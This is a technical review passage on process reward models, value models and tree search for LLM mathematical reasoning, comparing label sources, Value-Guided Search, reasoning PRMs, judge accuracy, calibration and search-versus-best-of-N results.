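Judging intermediate reasoning is hard outside mathematics too. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a judge to label the steps of a system that answers questions by searching documents. People agreed with 84% of its labels in a sample of 50 attempts. A frontier model then checked the labels. Its agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, although those steps made up just a tenth of the audit.

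A formal proof checker is stricter than a judge, but it can also reject a correct step if the step is translated badly. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates proof steps into Lean, a program that checks proofs. One step correctly stated that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*, but it was labelled an error because the translation used a name for this fact that the installed Lean library didn't accept.

### Comparing the label sources

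Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on each kind of label and tested them in two ways. The first test used the scorers to choose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The second was ProcessBench, whose F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a scorer locates the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one.

| Labels | Training examples | Choosing among eight answers | ProcessBench F1 |
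|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third as much data as the judge's labels. For choosing answers, they were slightly worse than the team's own completion labels. *Math-Shepherd* also found that completion labels beat human ones at choosing answers on MATH, though its completion labels had four times as much data and matched the generator more closely. A plain majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four scorers.

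Zhang and colleagues conclude that completion labels are inferior, and they are right for a PRM as they define it. But ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, while completion labels mostly measure value, and a wrong step that the generator can often repair should get a fairly high value. The low F1 is therefore weak evidence about how well the scorer would guide a search, and neither test compares siblings.

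The team combined the two sources by keeping a solution only if the judge and the completions placed the first mistake at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this smaller set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, built with this filter, reached an F1 of 73.5 and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, 1.4 points better than the majority vote.

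Some scorers estimate both whether a step is correct and how likely it is to lead to eventual success. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these, BiRM and DuaShepherd, which have a separate output for each estimate.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

The best-known negative report on step scorers is in *DeepSeek-R1*: the team tried both a PRM and MCTS early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects developed, summarises the objections to PRMs. General reasoning has no obvious fine-grained steps, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Retraining the PRM whenever the generator learns to exploit its errors would also complicate the process.

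For MCTS, the team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, ran the search, and used the results to train both the generator and a value model. They hoped to improve both by repeating this cycle, but it did not produce steady improvement. Text offers far more continuations than a chess position does, and every step of the search depended on a value model that was hard to train.

These were attempts to train a better generator. If the generator's weights are frozen, it can't learn to exploit the scorer, although search can still select prefixes that the scorer overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* itself says that MCTS can improve answers at test time when it has a pre-trained value model. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since used tree search in training too, in the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

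Defining steps and labelling them are still problems when scoring long chains of reasoning. Value-Guided Search avoids both by training its value model on outcomes.

### Value-Guided Search: collecting the data

Wang and colleagues started from 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those with ambiguous or uncheckable answers, which left about 50,000. They then built the training data as follows:

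1. Four DeepSeek models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrote a total of 14 chains of reasoning for each problem.
2. The team cut each chain at four random points, giving 56 prefixes per problem.
3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished each prefix once.
4. A program labelled each result as correct, incorrect or incomplete. Incomplete meant that the chain had reached the length limit of 16,384 tokens.
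5. The team dropped the problems on which all 56 completions had failed, about a tenth of the total.

This left 2.5 million labelled traces on 45,000 problems. The prefixes came from four models, which exposed the scorer to varied reasoning. One model wrote all the completions, so the scorer learned to predict only that model's chance of success.

Cutting chains at random points avoids the need to divide them into steps and saves a great deal of compute. A DeepSeek chain typically contains hundreds of line breaks. If it were divided into 300 steps, the *Math-Shepherd* method would need 2,400 completions to label it, while this method uses four.

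Anyone copying the method should check how it chooses cut points. The team wanted more cuts early in the chain, where success is harder to predict. But the paper's formula makes the probability of a cut proportional to the square root of its position, so only about 35% of cuts fall in the first half.

### Training on three outcomes

The value model has the same design as the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, but its last layer outputs probabilities for the three outcomes. For a batch *B* of examples, with question *xᵢ*, prefix *yᵢ*, completion *zᵢ* and outcome *κᵢ*, the loss is

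$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{1}{|z_i|}\sum_{h}\ln f_\theta\big(x_i,\,y_i,\,z_i^{:h}\big)[\kappa_i]$$

Here *zᵢ* with the superscript *:h* means the first *h* tokens of the completion, and *f*[*κ*] is the probability that the value model gives to outcome *κ*. The value model predicts the final outcome repeatedly as the completion gets longer. Each prefix is a valid training example because the model that wrote it also wrote the rest of the completion. The value of a prefix is the predicted probability of "correct".

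A single completion is a very noisy label for the value of its prefix. If that value is 30%, a completion reaches the correct answer three times in ten on average. But over many similar prefixes, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 30%, so training averages the labels across prefixes, much as *Math-Shepherd* averages eight completions of the same prefix.

Excluding data generation, training took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 3,100 GPU-hours, compared with four for ReProbe.

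### How much came from scoring and how much from search

At test time, the generator writes two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens for each prefix, and the search keeps the half of the extended prefixes that the value model scores highest. A chain has at most four blocks, so the search prunes only a few times per chain. With a budget of 256, 128 answers remain for a final vote weighted by value. In tests on AIME 2024 with blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens, 4,096 worked best at all three budgets tested.

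These are the averages over AIME and HMMT in 2024 and 2025, with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a budget of 256:

| Scorer | Vote weighted by score | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Ranking model trained on the same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |

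Weighting the votes on finished answers by the value model's scores raised accuracy by 3.5 points without any search. Also using the value model to guide the search added another 2.5 points.

The four contests have 120 problems in total, so the search gain is about three problems. The error bars are 1.4 points for the weighted vote and 1.0 for the search, so the table alone is not strong evidence that search helped. Wang and colleagues also ran the same search with blocks chosen at random, keeping the value-weighted vote at the end, and accuracy was lower at every budget. The value model's choices between blocks therefore did contribute. The vote was also needed, since search brought no similar benefit when the system returned the highest-valued answer instead.

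The team chose the best version of the value model by its results on AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test contests. This probably didn't inflate the average much, because AIME 2024 had the smallest gain over majority voting, from 71.0% to 72.0%. On the other three contests, accuracy rose by 7 to 8.5 points.

The two 7-billion-parameter PRMs gained only 0.4 points from search. This doesn't show that outcome labels are generally better than step labels, because the value model had trained on long chains from the same family of generators, while the PRMs were probably scoring text unlike their training data. The ranking model, which is a closer comparison, trained on pairs of right and wrong complete responses from the same dataset and also gained from search. This suggests that suitable training data accounts for part of the value model's success.

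The paper reports two different budgets for its headline result of 45.7%. The abstract gives 64 generations, but the results table and the main discussion give 256. The correct number is almost certainly 256, because the table compares the result with a majority vote over 256 answers.

### Guiding stronger generators

Wang and colleagues also used the same value model to guide larger DeepSeek generators:

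| Generator | Budget | Majority vote | Value-guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 points |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 points |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 points |

The average for the 14-billion-parameter generator combines very different results. Search gained 6.1 points on both AIME 2024 and HMMT 2024 and one point on HMMT 2025. On AIME 2025 it scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0% for majority voting, a loss of about two problems.

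One possible reason is that the value model predicts whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model would succeed. This does no harm if a stronger generator is simply more successful from every prefix, because the order stays the same. The order can also change, as in this invented example:

| Prefix | 1.5B model succeeds | 14B model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a short algebraic argument | 20% | 90% |
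| Begins a long check of cases | 50% | 70% |

A perfect value model for the weak generator chooses to check cases, and the strong generator does 20 points worse as a result. The training data may make such mistakes more likely. The team dropped every problem that the 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, so the value model had no examples of the hardest problems, where a stronger generator has the most to gain. The loss also covers only the completions, so the value model learned to score positions nearly all of which were in text the weak model wrote.

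Wang and colleagues suspect that the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning was increasingly unlike the value model's training data, and they recommend retraining on completions from a comparable generator. But they also cut the budget each time they moved to a larger generator. With a budget of 64, the search ends with only 32 answers to vote on, and the value model has fewer alternatives to choose from. This may partly explain the smaller gain.

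The value model's own size is another possible cause. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a similar problem even though it doesn't use the 1.5-billion-parameter model's completions. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat majority voting by 1.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter generator but fell 0.3 points behind with a 72-billion-parameter one. The 72-billion-parameter PRM still beat majority voting by half a point with the larger generator. *Math-Shepherd* also reports that using a small scorer with a large generator gave worse results than majority voting.

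A builder could separate the causes by training two value models of the same size, one on the weak generator's completions and one on the strong generator's, and comparing them at the same budget. The gain at 7 billion parameters is good evidence that a value learned from a weaker model can transfer, but without this comparison the result at 14 billion remains ambiguous.

### What the scoring costs

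Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring adds only 0.024% to the compute of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. They count about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and four scoring calls per chain:

$$\frac{2\times 1.5\ \text{billion}\times 4}{2\times 1.5\ \text{billion}\times 16{,}384}=0.024\%$$

The 4 in the numerator counts one token per call. But the value model can't score a block without processing all 4,096 of its tokens, and over four blocks it has to read all 16,384. On the same counting rule, the value model then needs as many operations as a generator of equal size:

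| Generator | Scoring, as a share of generation compute |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 100% |
| 7B | 21% |
| 14B | 11% |

These figures assume that the system stores the value model's results for earlier blocks. If the value model rereads the whole prefix each time, it processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 blocks per chain instead of 4, so scoring takes 2.5 times as much compute.

The added delay should be much smaller than the table suggests, because a model can read a block's tokens in parallel but generates them one at a time. But "well under 1%" is still wrong as a measure of compute. The comparison between search and the weighted vote remains fair because both score their answers, but the claimed savings over majority voting need to be recalculated. With the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a guided search with a budget of 256 uses roughly as much compute as a majority vote over 512 answers.

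Shorter answers recover a little of this. The search's answers averaged 11,219 tokens, compared with 12,793 for the unguided model, which hit the length limit on up to half of its attempts. The value model treats an unfinished chain as a failure, which should favor direct reasoning.

### Scorers that reason before grading

The scorers so far output a number straight away. A *reasoning PRM* first writes an analysis of the step and then gives its verdict. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, explain that many of these scorers get their number from the raw scores, *q*, that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" after the analysis:

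$$r=\frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}+e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

*GenPRM* also writes and runs a short Python program to check each step, then scores the step using the output. It can repeat this process and average the scores, so a builder can use more compute for scoring as well as for generation. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 from three passes would average to 0.63.

Zhao and colleagues report these results on ProcessBench:

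| Scorer | F1, one pass | F1, eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no written reasoning, 7B | 60.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | – |
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Written reasoning raised the 7-billion-parameter scorer's result by 15 points in a single pass, and with eight passes the scorer beat a conventional PRM ten times its size. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. The eight-pass score was still 79.3 without the Python programs, so a builder can leave them out and lose little. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that wrote *GenPRM*'s training examples, scored 83.7 with no special training, so a builder who can run a 32-billion-parameter scorer may not need to train one.

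*GenPRM* used only 23,000 training examples, but they took a lot of work to produce. The team sampled up to 2,048 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, sampled 32 to 128 completions from each step, had QwQ-32B write and check analyses of the steps, and discarded about half of the candidates.

The heavier computation comes at test time. A conventional scorer reads a step in one parallel pass, while a reasoning PRM has to generate its analysis token by token. If it wrote 500 tokens about each of 20 steps, one pass over a solution would take 10,000 tokens and eight passes would take 80,000, which could be far more than the solution itself. On AMC23, Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote made better use of a small token budget than *GenPRM*, which did better only when the budget was large.

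A general reasoning model can also score answers by comparing them in pairs. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, choose among eight answers in a knockout tournament, which takes seven written comparisons. It averaged 67.6%, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which uses much less compute. When QwQ-32B-Preview graded each answer separately, it averaged 65.3%, less than a majority vote.

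By 2026 there were many variations on the idea. Zheng and colleagues list eight, including GM-PRM, which handles problems with images. Liu and colleagues describe StepWiser, which learns to write its analyses by reinforcement learning, with labels based on how much each passage changes the success rate. They conclude that reasoning scorers are generally more accurate than conventional ones but take more compute to run and are harder to train, so they recommend conventional scorers when compute is limited. The extra compute is a particular problem for block search, because the system needs a score for every candidate block, including the half it will discard, and generation has to wait while the scorer writes.

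## Checking whether a value model is accurate enough to guide search

Before relying on a value model, a builder should test it on the decisions the search will make, using the same generator and kind of problem as the finished system.

### What to measure

The sibling test for confidence scores, which compares the scores of alternative continuations with their estimated values, also works for an external value model. It gives four useful measurements:

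- **Sibling accuracy** is how often the better of two continuations of the same prefix gets the higher score. Mistakes between continuations of nearly equal value do little harm, so large gaps should count for more. *MedCoast* builds the size of the gap into its training loss for the same reason.
- **Survival** is how often the search keeps at least one viable continuation (one that can still lead to the right answer) when there is one to keep.
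- **Accuracy by depth** repeats both measurements at different distances from the end of the solution.
- **Calibration** matters if the scores will also decide how much computation to spend.

Survival should be compared with a random baseline. If four of eight candidates are viable and the search keeps two, a random choice keeps at least one viable candidate 79% of the time, so a scorer with 80% survival would be barely better than chance.

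### How accurate a scorer has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tried to find how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to be worthwhile. They used CodeLlama-13B to write database queries for two datasets, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for the school math word problems in GSM8K. They simulated a scorer with access to the correct result, which returned the true score *s* with probability *τ* and 1 − *s* otherwise.

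If *s* is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one, the simulated scorer orders a pair correctly when neither score flips, and ties when exactly one does. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC}=\tau^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\tau(1-\tau)=\tau$$

A setting of 0.9 therefore means that a right program beats a wrong one 90% of the time. (The database tasks gave partial credit, so there the match is only approximate.)

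At settings of 0.8 and below, tree search did worse than re-ranking, which is another name for best-of-N. At 0.9 it moved ahead. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. The team then measured how often real models scored the right program above the wrong one:

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
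| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, shown the program's output | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

CodeLlama-13B, judging its own kind of output, performed close to chance on two of the three datasets. Running the programs helped a great deal with database queries, partly because CodeLlama often preferred queries that could not run.

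Even 90% accuracy did not guarantee that tree search would outperform re-ranking. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged programs with access to their output, tree search scored 66.0% on Spider and 22.7% on Bird, compared with 67.0% and 22.3% for re-ranking. One likely reason is that the simulated mistakes were random, so a good program could score badly once and well the next time. A real scorer tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs.

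These models are now old, and the 90% threshold applies to an unusual kind of search, in which the generator finished every partial program before the scorer saw it. That step also explains most of the delay. The models struggled when Chen and colleagues had them score partial programs directly. The threshold is therefore a rough guide to how accurate a scorer may need to be for tree search when it sees finished programs. A search that scores partial programs needs its own test.

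A better scorer would not have fixed every error either. The team examined 52 database questions that, with its fine-tuned scorer, re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 29 of them the scorer preferred a wrong program, and in the other 23 the search stopped before it found a correct one.

### How well current models judge steps

Models have improved a lot since then, but so have the generators whose mistakes they have to find. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps.

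The table reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so guessing scores 50%. It also reports the F1 score for finding the first mistake, the measure ProcessBench uses.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on steps | F1 for the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 37.3 |
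| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6% | 32.5 |

The 72-billion-parameter PRM has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, so its score fell by more than half. The problems were harder than those in ProcessBench, the generators were stronger, and the markers applied a stricter standard than PRMs usually learn, rejecting steps that were true but insufficiently justified. The weaker language models that the team prompted as judges failed by accepting nearly every step, so their scores would hardly separate the candidates in a search.

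Longer reasoning improved the judges. GPT-OSS-120B's balanced F1 on steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B made little difference, although averaging eight passes did help *GenPRM*.

Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were also easier for the judges to catch than those of the two stronger generators. A scorer that passes a test on a weak generator's mistakes may therefore fail on a stronger generator's mistakes.

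Newer models still miss many errors in advanced proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, a balanced F1 of 76.0. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. When judges also had to give sound reasons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, at 65.1.

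Checking an agent's work against explicit criteria seems to be easier. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.97 on criteria about how an agent had carried out its task, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.93. Running the whole benchmark cost $298 with Sol and $7.80 with Luna.

Like ProcessBench, these benchmarks test whether a judge can tell if work is correct, not how well it ranks siblings. The strongest judges also present a practical difficulty, since anyone who can afford to have GPT-5.5 check every step of a 7-billion-parameter model's work could ask GPT-5.5 to solve the problem instead.

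### Search against best-of-N on 23 benchmarks

The broadest direct test is by Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its matching scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Each benchmark counts equally in these averages:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
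|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's last score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Keep the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Keep the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |
| At least one of 8 answers is right | 79.8% | 82 million |

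No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse, but they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. The simplest search, which keeps the best of six next steps, was the only one that saved tokens, and it lost about a point of accuracy. The last row shows that a perfect scorer could have reached 79.8% without any search, because the generator had already written a right answer to that share of the questions. The PRM failed to pick out the right answer for about 7% of all questions.

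Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, reached a final answer in only 52.7% of its runs. A short prefix has had few chances to go wrong, so it can easily outscore a longer one, and the search may keep returning to the beginning of the tree. Much of the loss therefore comes from how the method uses the scores.

One outlier also lowers the MCTS average. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, MCTS scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%.

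Search did better on the hardest problems. Of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025, MCTS solved 15, beam search 14 and best-of-8 9. At least one of the eight sampled answers was right on 13 problems, so MCTS solved at least two that sampling had missed. The counts are small, and best-of-N with eleven times as many samples would probably have found more solutions too. The study is good evidence that this PRM does not justify tree search on ordinary problems, but weaker evidence about hard ones.

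### Why a scorer can choose answers well and still misdirect search

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the problem to the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Part of that fall is unavoidable, because an early prefix leaves the outcome open. Let *V* be the true value of a prefix and *p* the overall success rate. Even a perfect value model would have a correlation of only

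$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of }V}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Suppose half of all early prefixes have a value of 60% and the other half 80%. Even a perfect model's scores would then have a correlation of only 0.22 with the final result. Near the end, most prefixes are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, so the correlation can approach 1. A fall from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore doesn't prove that the PRM gets worse further from the end. A cleaner test would compare its scores with estimated values at each depth. The correlations are also computed across different questions, so some of the 0.37 may reflect how hard each question was.

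Two other results suggest that the early scores are weak. Choosing among 20 next steps was no better than choosing among 6, although more options should help when the scores are accurate. MCTS, the best of the tree searches, used the PRM only to score finished solutions.

An invented example shows how the same scorer can succeed at one job and fail at the other:

| Line of reasoning | Final answer | Score after the first step | Score when finished |
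|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| B | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| D | Right | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Best-of-4 finishes all four lines and returns D. A beam search that keeps two prefixes after the first step drops D and uses the rest of its budget on A and B, so it can't return a right answer even if its final scores are perfect.

A search also has to compare continuations of the same partial solution, which are harder to tell apart than independent answers, and it relies on the scorer repeatedly. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) argue that partial solutions that can't lead to a correct answer become more likely to receive falsely high scores as the reasoning gets longer.

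A search can avoid weak early scores by finishing every candidate before scoring it. *GPRM* (2026) scores each step together with a complete continuation, so a search with eight candidates must generate eight full continuations at every step. A ten-step solution then requires generating 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 steps, compared with 80 for best-of-8.

### Gains that shrink as the budget grows

With a larger search budget, the scorer has more candidates to score wrongly. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. As scorers for each generator, they trained a value model on solution outcomes and a PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

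With a single finished solution, search was well ahead. With 32, it was behind on both GSM8K and MATH. The table shows search's lead over sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
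| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors search because it counts only finished solutions. The beam search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as sampling did. At equal compute, sampling would catch up with search even sooner.

To find where each failed search went wrong, Yu and colleagues completed the candidate prefixes several times. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the generator had written at least one viable prefix at some step, but the search discarded every viable prefix at that step.

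They also tested a near-random baseline, which drew eight of the 64 candidates at random with a slight preference for high scores, instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring ones. At the highest temperature setting, a candidate scored 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one scored 0. This nearly random choice kept a viable prefix more often than the value model's ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on the hardest level when that level was left out of training. The eight highest-scoring candidates may have resembled each other and failed together.

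Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every answer, as with formal proofs. Otherwise the system has to pick one answer, and extra coverage helps only if it can identify the right one. So a method with lower coverage isn't always less accurate. Value-Guided Search was still more accurate than majority voting at a budget of 256.

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about large budgets. They found that MCTS worked best on mathematics when compute was plentiful, and they recommend best-of-N when it is limited. They trained PRMs with up to 72 billion parameters, while Yu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter scorers and did not test larger ones. A better scorer may move the crossing point to a higher budget, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

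The ranking of scorers can also depend on the width of the search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several scorers in a four-prefix beam search, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator. The paper's own scorer, trained on both step and outcome labels, had its clearest advantage when each prefix had more continuations. With twelve continuations per prefix, its 4-billion-parameter version beat an outcome-trained scorer by 4.9% on MATH500. A PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the width. A builder should therefore test a scorer at the width and budget the system will use, and include plain sampling in the comparison.

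### When calibration matters

Many PRMs give scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities of success. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared these scores with the success rates of repeated completions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B usually overestimated the chance of success, especially for weak generators and hard problems. This is to be expected, because a PRM's input includes the prefix but doesn't identify the model that will finish it.

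The team then retrained the PRM's output layer on completions of 500 MATH questions by the generator in use. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed success:

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

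The tiny error for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is weak evidence of a good scorer. That model solves about 0.4% of the problems, so a scorer that always predicted failure would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking.

As with confidence scores, ranking doesn't need calibration. Calibration matters when the system uses the scores to set its budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed to get at least one right answer with probability *C* is

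$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For a 99% chance of success, a question with *p* = 0.1 needs 44 attempts. If the PRM reports 0.9 instead, the formula asks for two, and the real chance that either is right is only 19%.

In the experiments, with the original PRM and a limit of 64 attempts per question, the formula allocated about one attempt to each MATH500 question. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell to 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for best-of-64. The retrained PRM predicts a conservative estimate as well as a typical one. With it, Llama-3.2-1B reached 46.2% using 64% of the budget, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.7% using 23%, compared with 85.4% for the full 64 attempts. On AIME, the system nearly always allocated more than 90% of the budget, so it saved little compute on the problems that use the most.

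Recalibration does not fix a scorer that ranks badly. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) achieved better calibration than this method, but only for PRMs that already ranked reliably.

### Whether the scorers had the wrong training data

A defender of search can reply that most of these PRMs learned from short solutions and never had a fair test on long reasoning. Park and colleagues have results that support this. They used the same PRM for best-of-64 and for a beam search that kept eight prefixes and wrote eight continuations of each. On MATH500 the results were:

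| Generator | Best-of-64 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 86.4% | 82.8% |

Search helped all four generators that write short solutions and hurt both reasoning models. The PRM was still useful for choosing among the reasoning models' finished answers, since best-of-64 was far better than a single attempt.

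Less search worked better for the reasoning models. When the recalibrated scores determined how many continuations to write, beam search accuracy rose to 85.4% with the distilled Llama and 87.4% with the distilled Qwen, while generating less than 40% as much. So the PRM was still somewhat useful on long chains, but giving it more candidates made the results worse. The recalibration may also have improved the ranking, because the team trained it on each generator's own completions.

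However, the reply doesn't explain every failure. In the 23-benchmark study, search brought no gain even though the generator writes solutions of about ten steps and the PRM learned from data generated by the same family of models. Yu and colleagues trained their value model on their generator's own solutions, and search still fell behind at large budgets.

A change of subject may matter less to a value model than a change in the form of the reasoning, at least when the model is choosing among finished answers. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 22.6% on LiveCodeBench with a PRM trained on mathematics, 18.7% with a PRM trained on code, and 15.6% with a majority vote. QwQ-32B, which writes long chains of thought, scored 41.9% with either PRM and 40.1% with the vote.

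Some scorers are now trained on long reasoning. Value-Guided Search trained its scorer this way and gained from search, while two standard PRMs gained very little on the same task. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) is also designed for long chains, but in tests by Pandit and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 28.7 for finding the first mistake, slightly below the 32.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The tests used exam-style proofs rather than raw chains of thought, so they are weak evidence of how well it scores the long chains it was built for. They do show that a scorer trained on long reasoning still needs testing on the text it will rank.

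## Limiting the damage from scoring errors in long reasoning

A search that deletes prefixes needs its scorer to be right many times in a row. Suppose a search keeps a single prefix and makes ten choices, each right with probability 0.9. If one wrong choice is enough to rule out a correct answer, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of searches can still reach a correct answer after all ten. If each choice is right with probability 0.99, about 90% can.

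This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, that every mistake is fatal, and that the generator produces at least one good continuation each time. Real generators sometimes repair a mistake later. If they repaired half of them, the chance of a fatal choice would fall from 10% to 5%, and 60% of searches would avoid one.

The number of choices a search makes matters as much as their accuracy. Wang and colleagues' block search makes at most four choices per chain, so if each choice were right 90% of the time, at least 66% of chains would contain no wrong choice. A search that made 300 choices in the same chain would need 99.86% accuracy to do as well.

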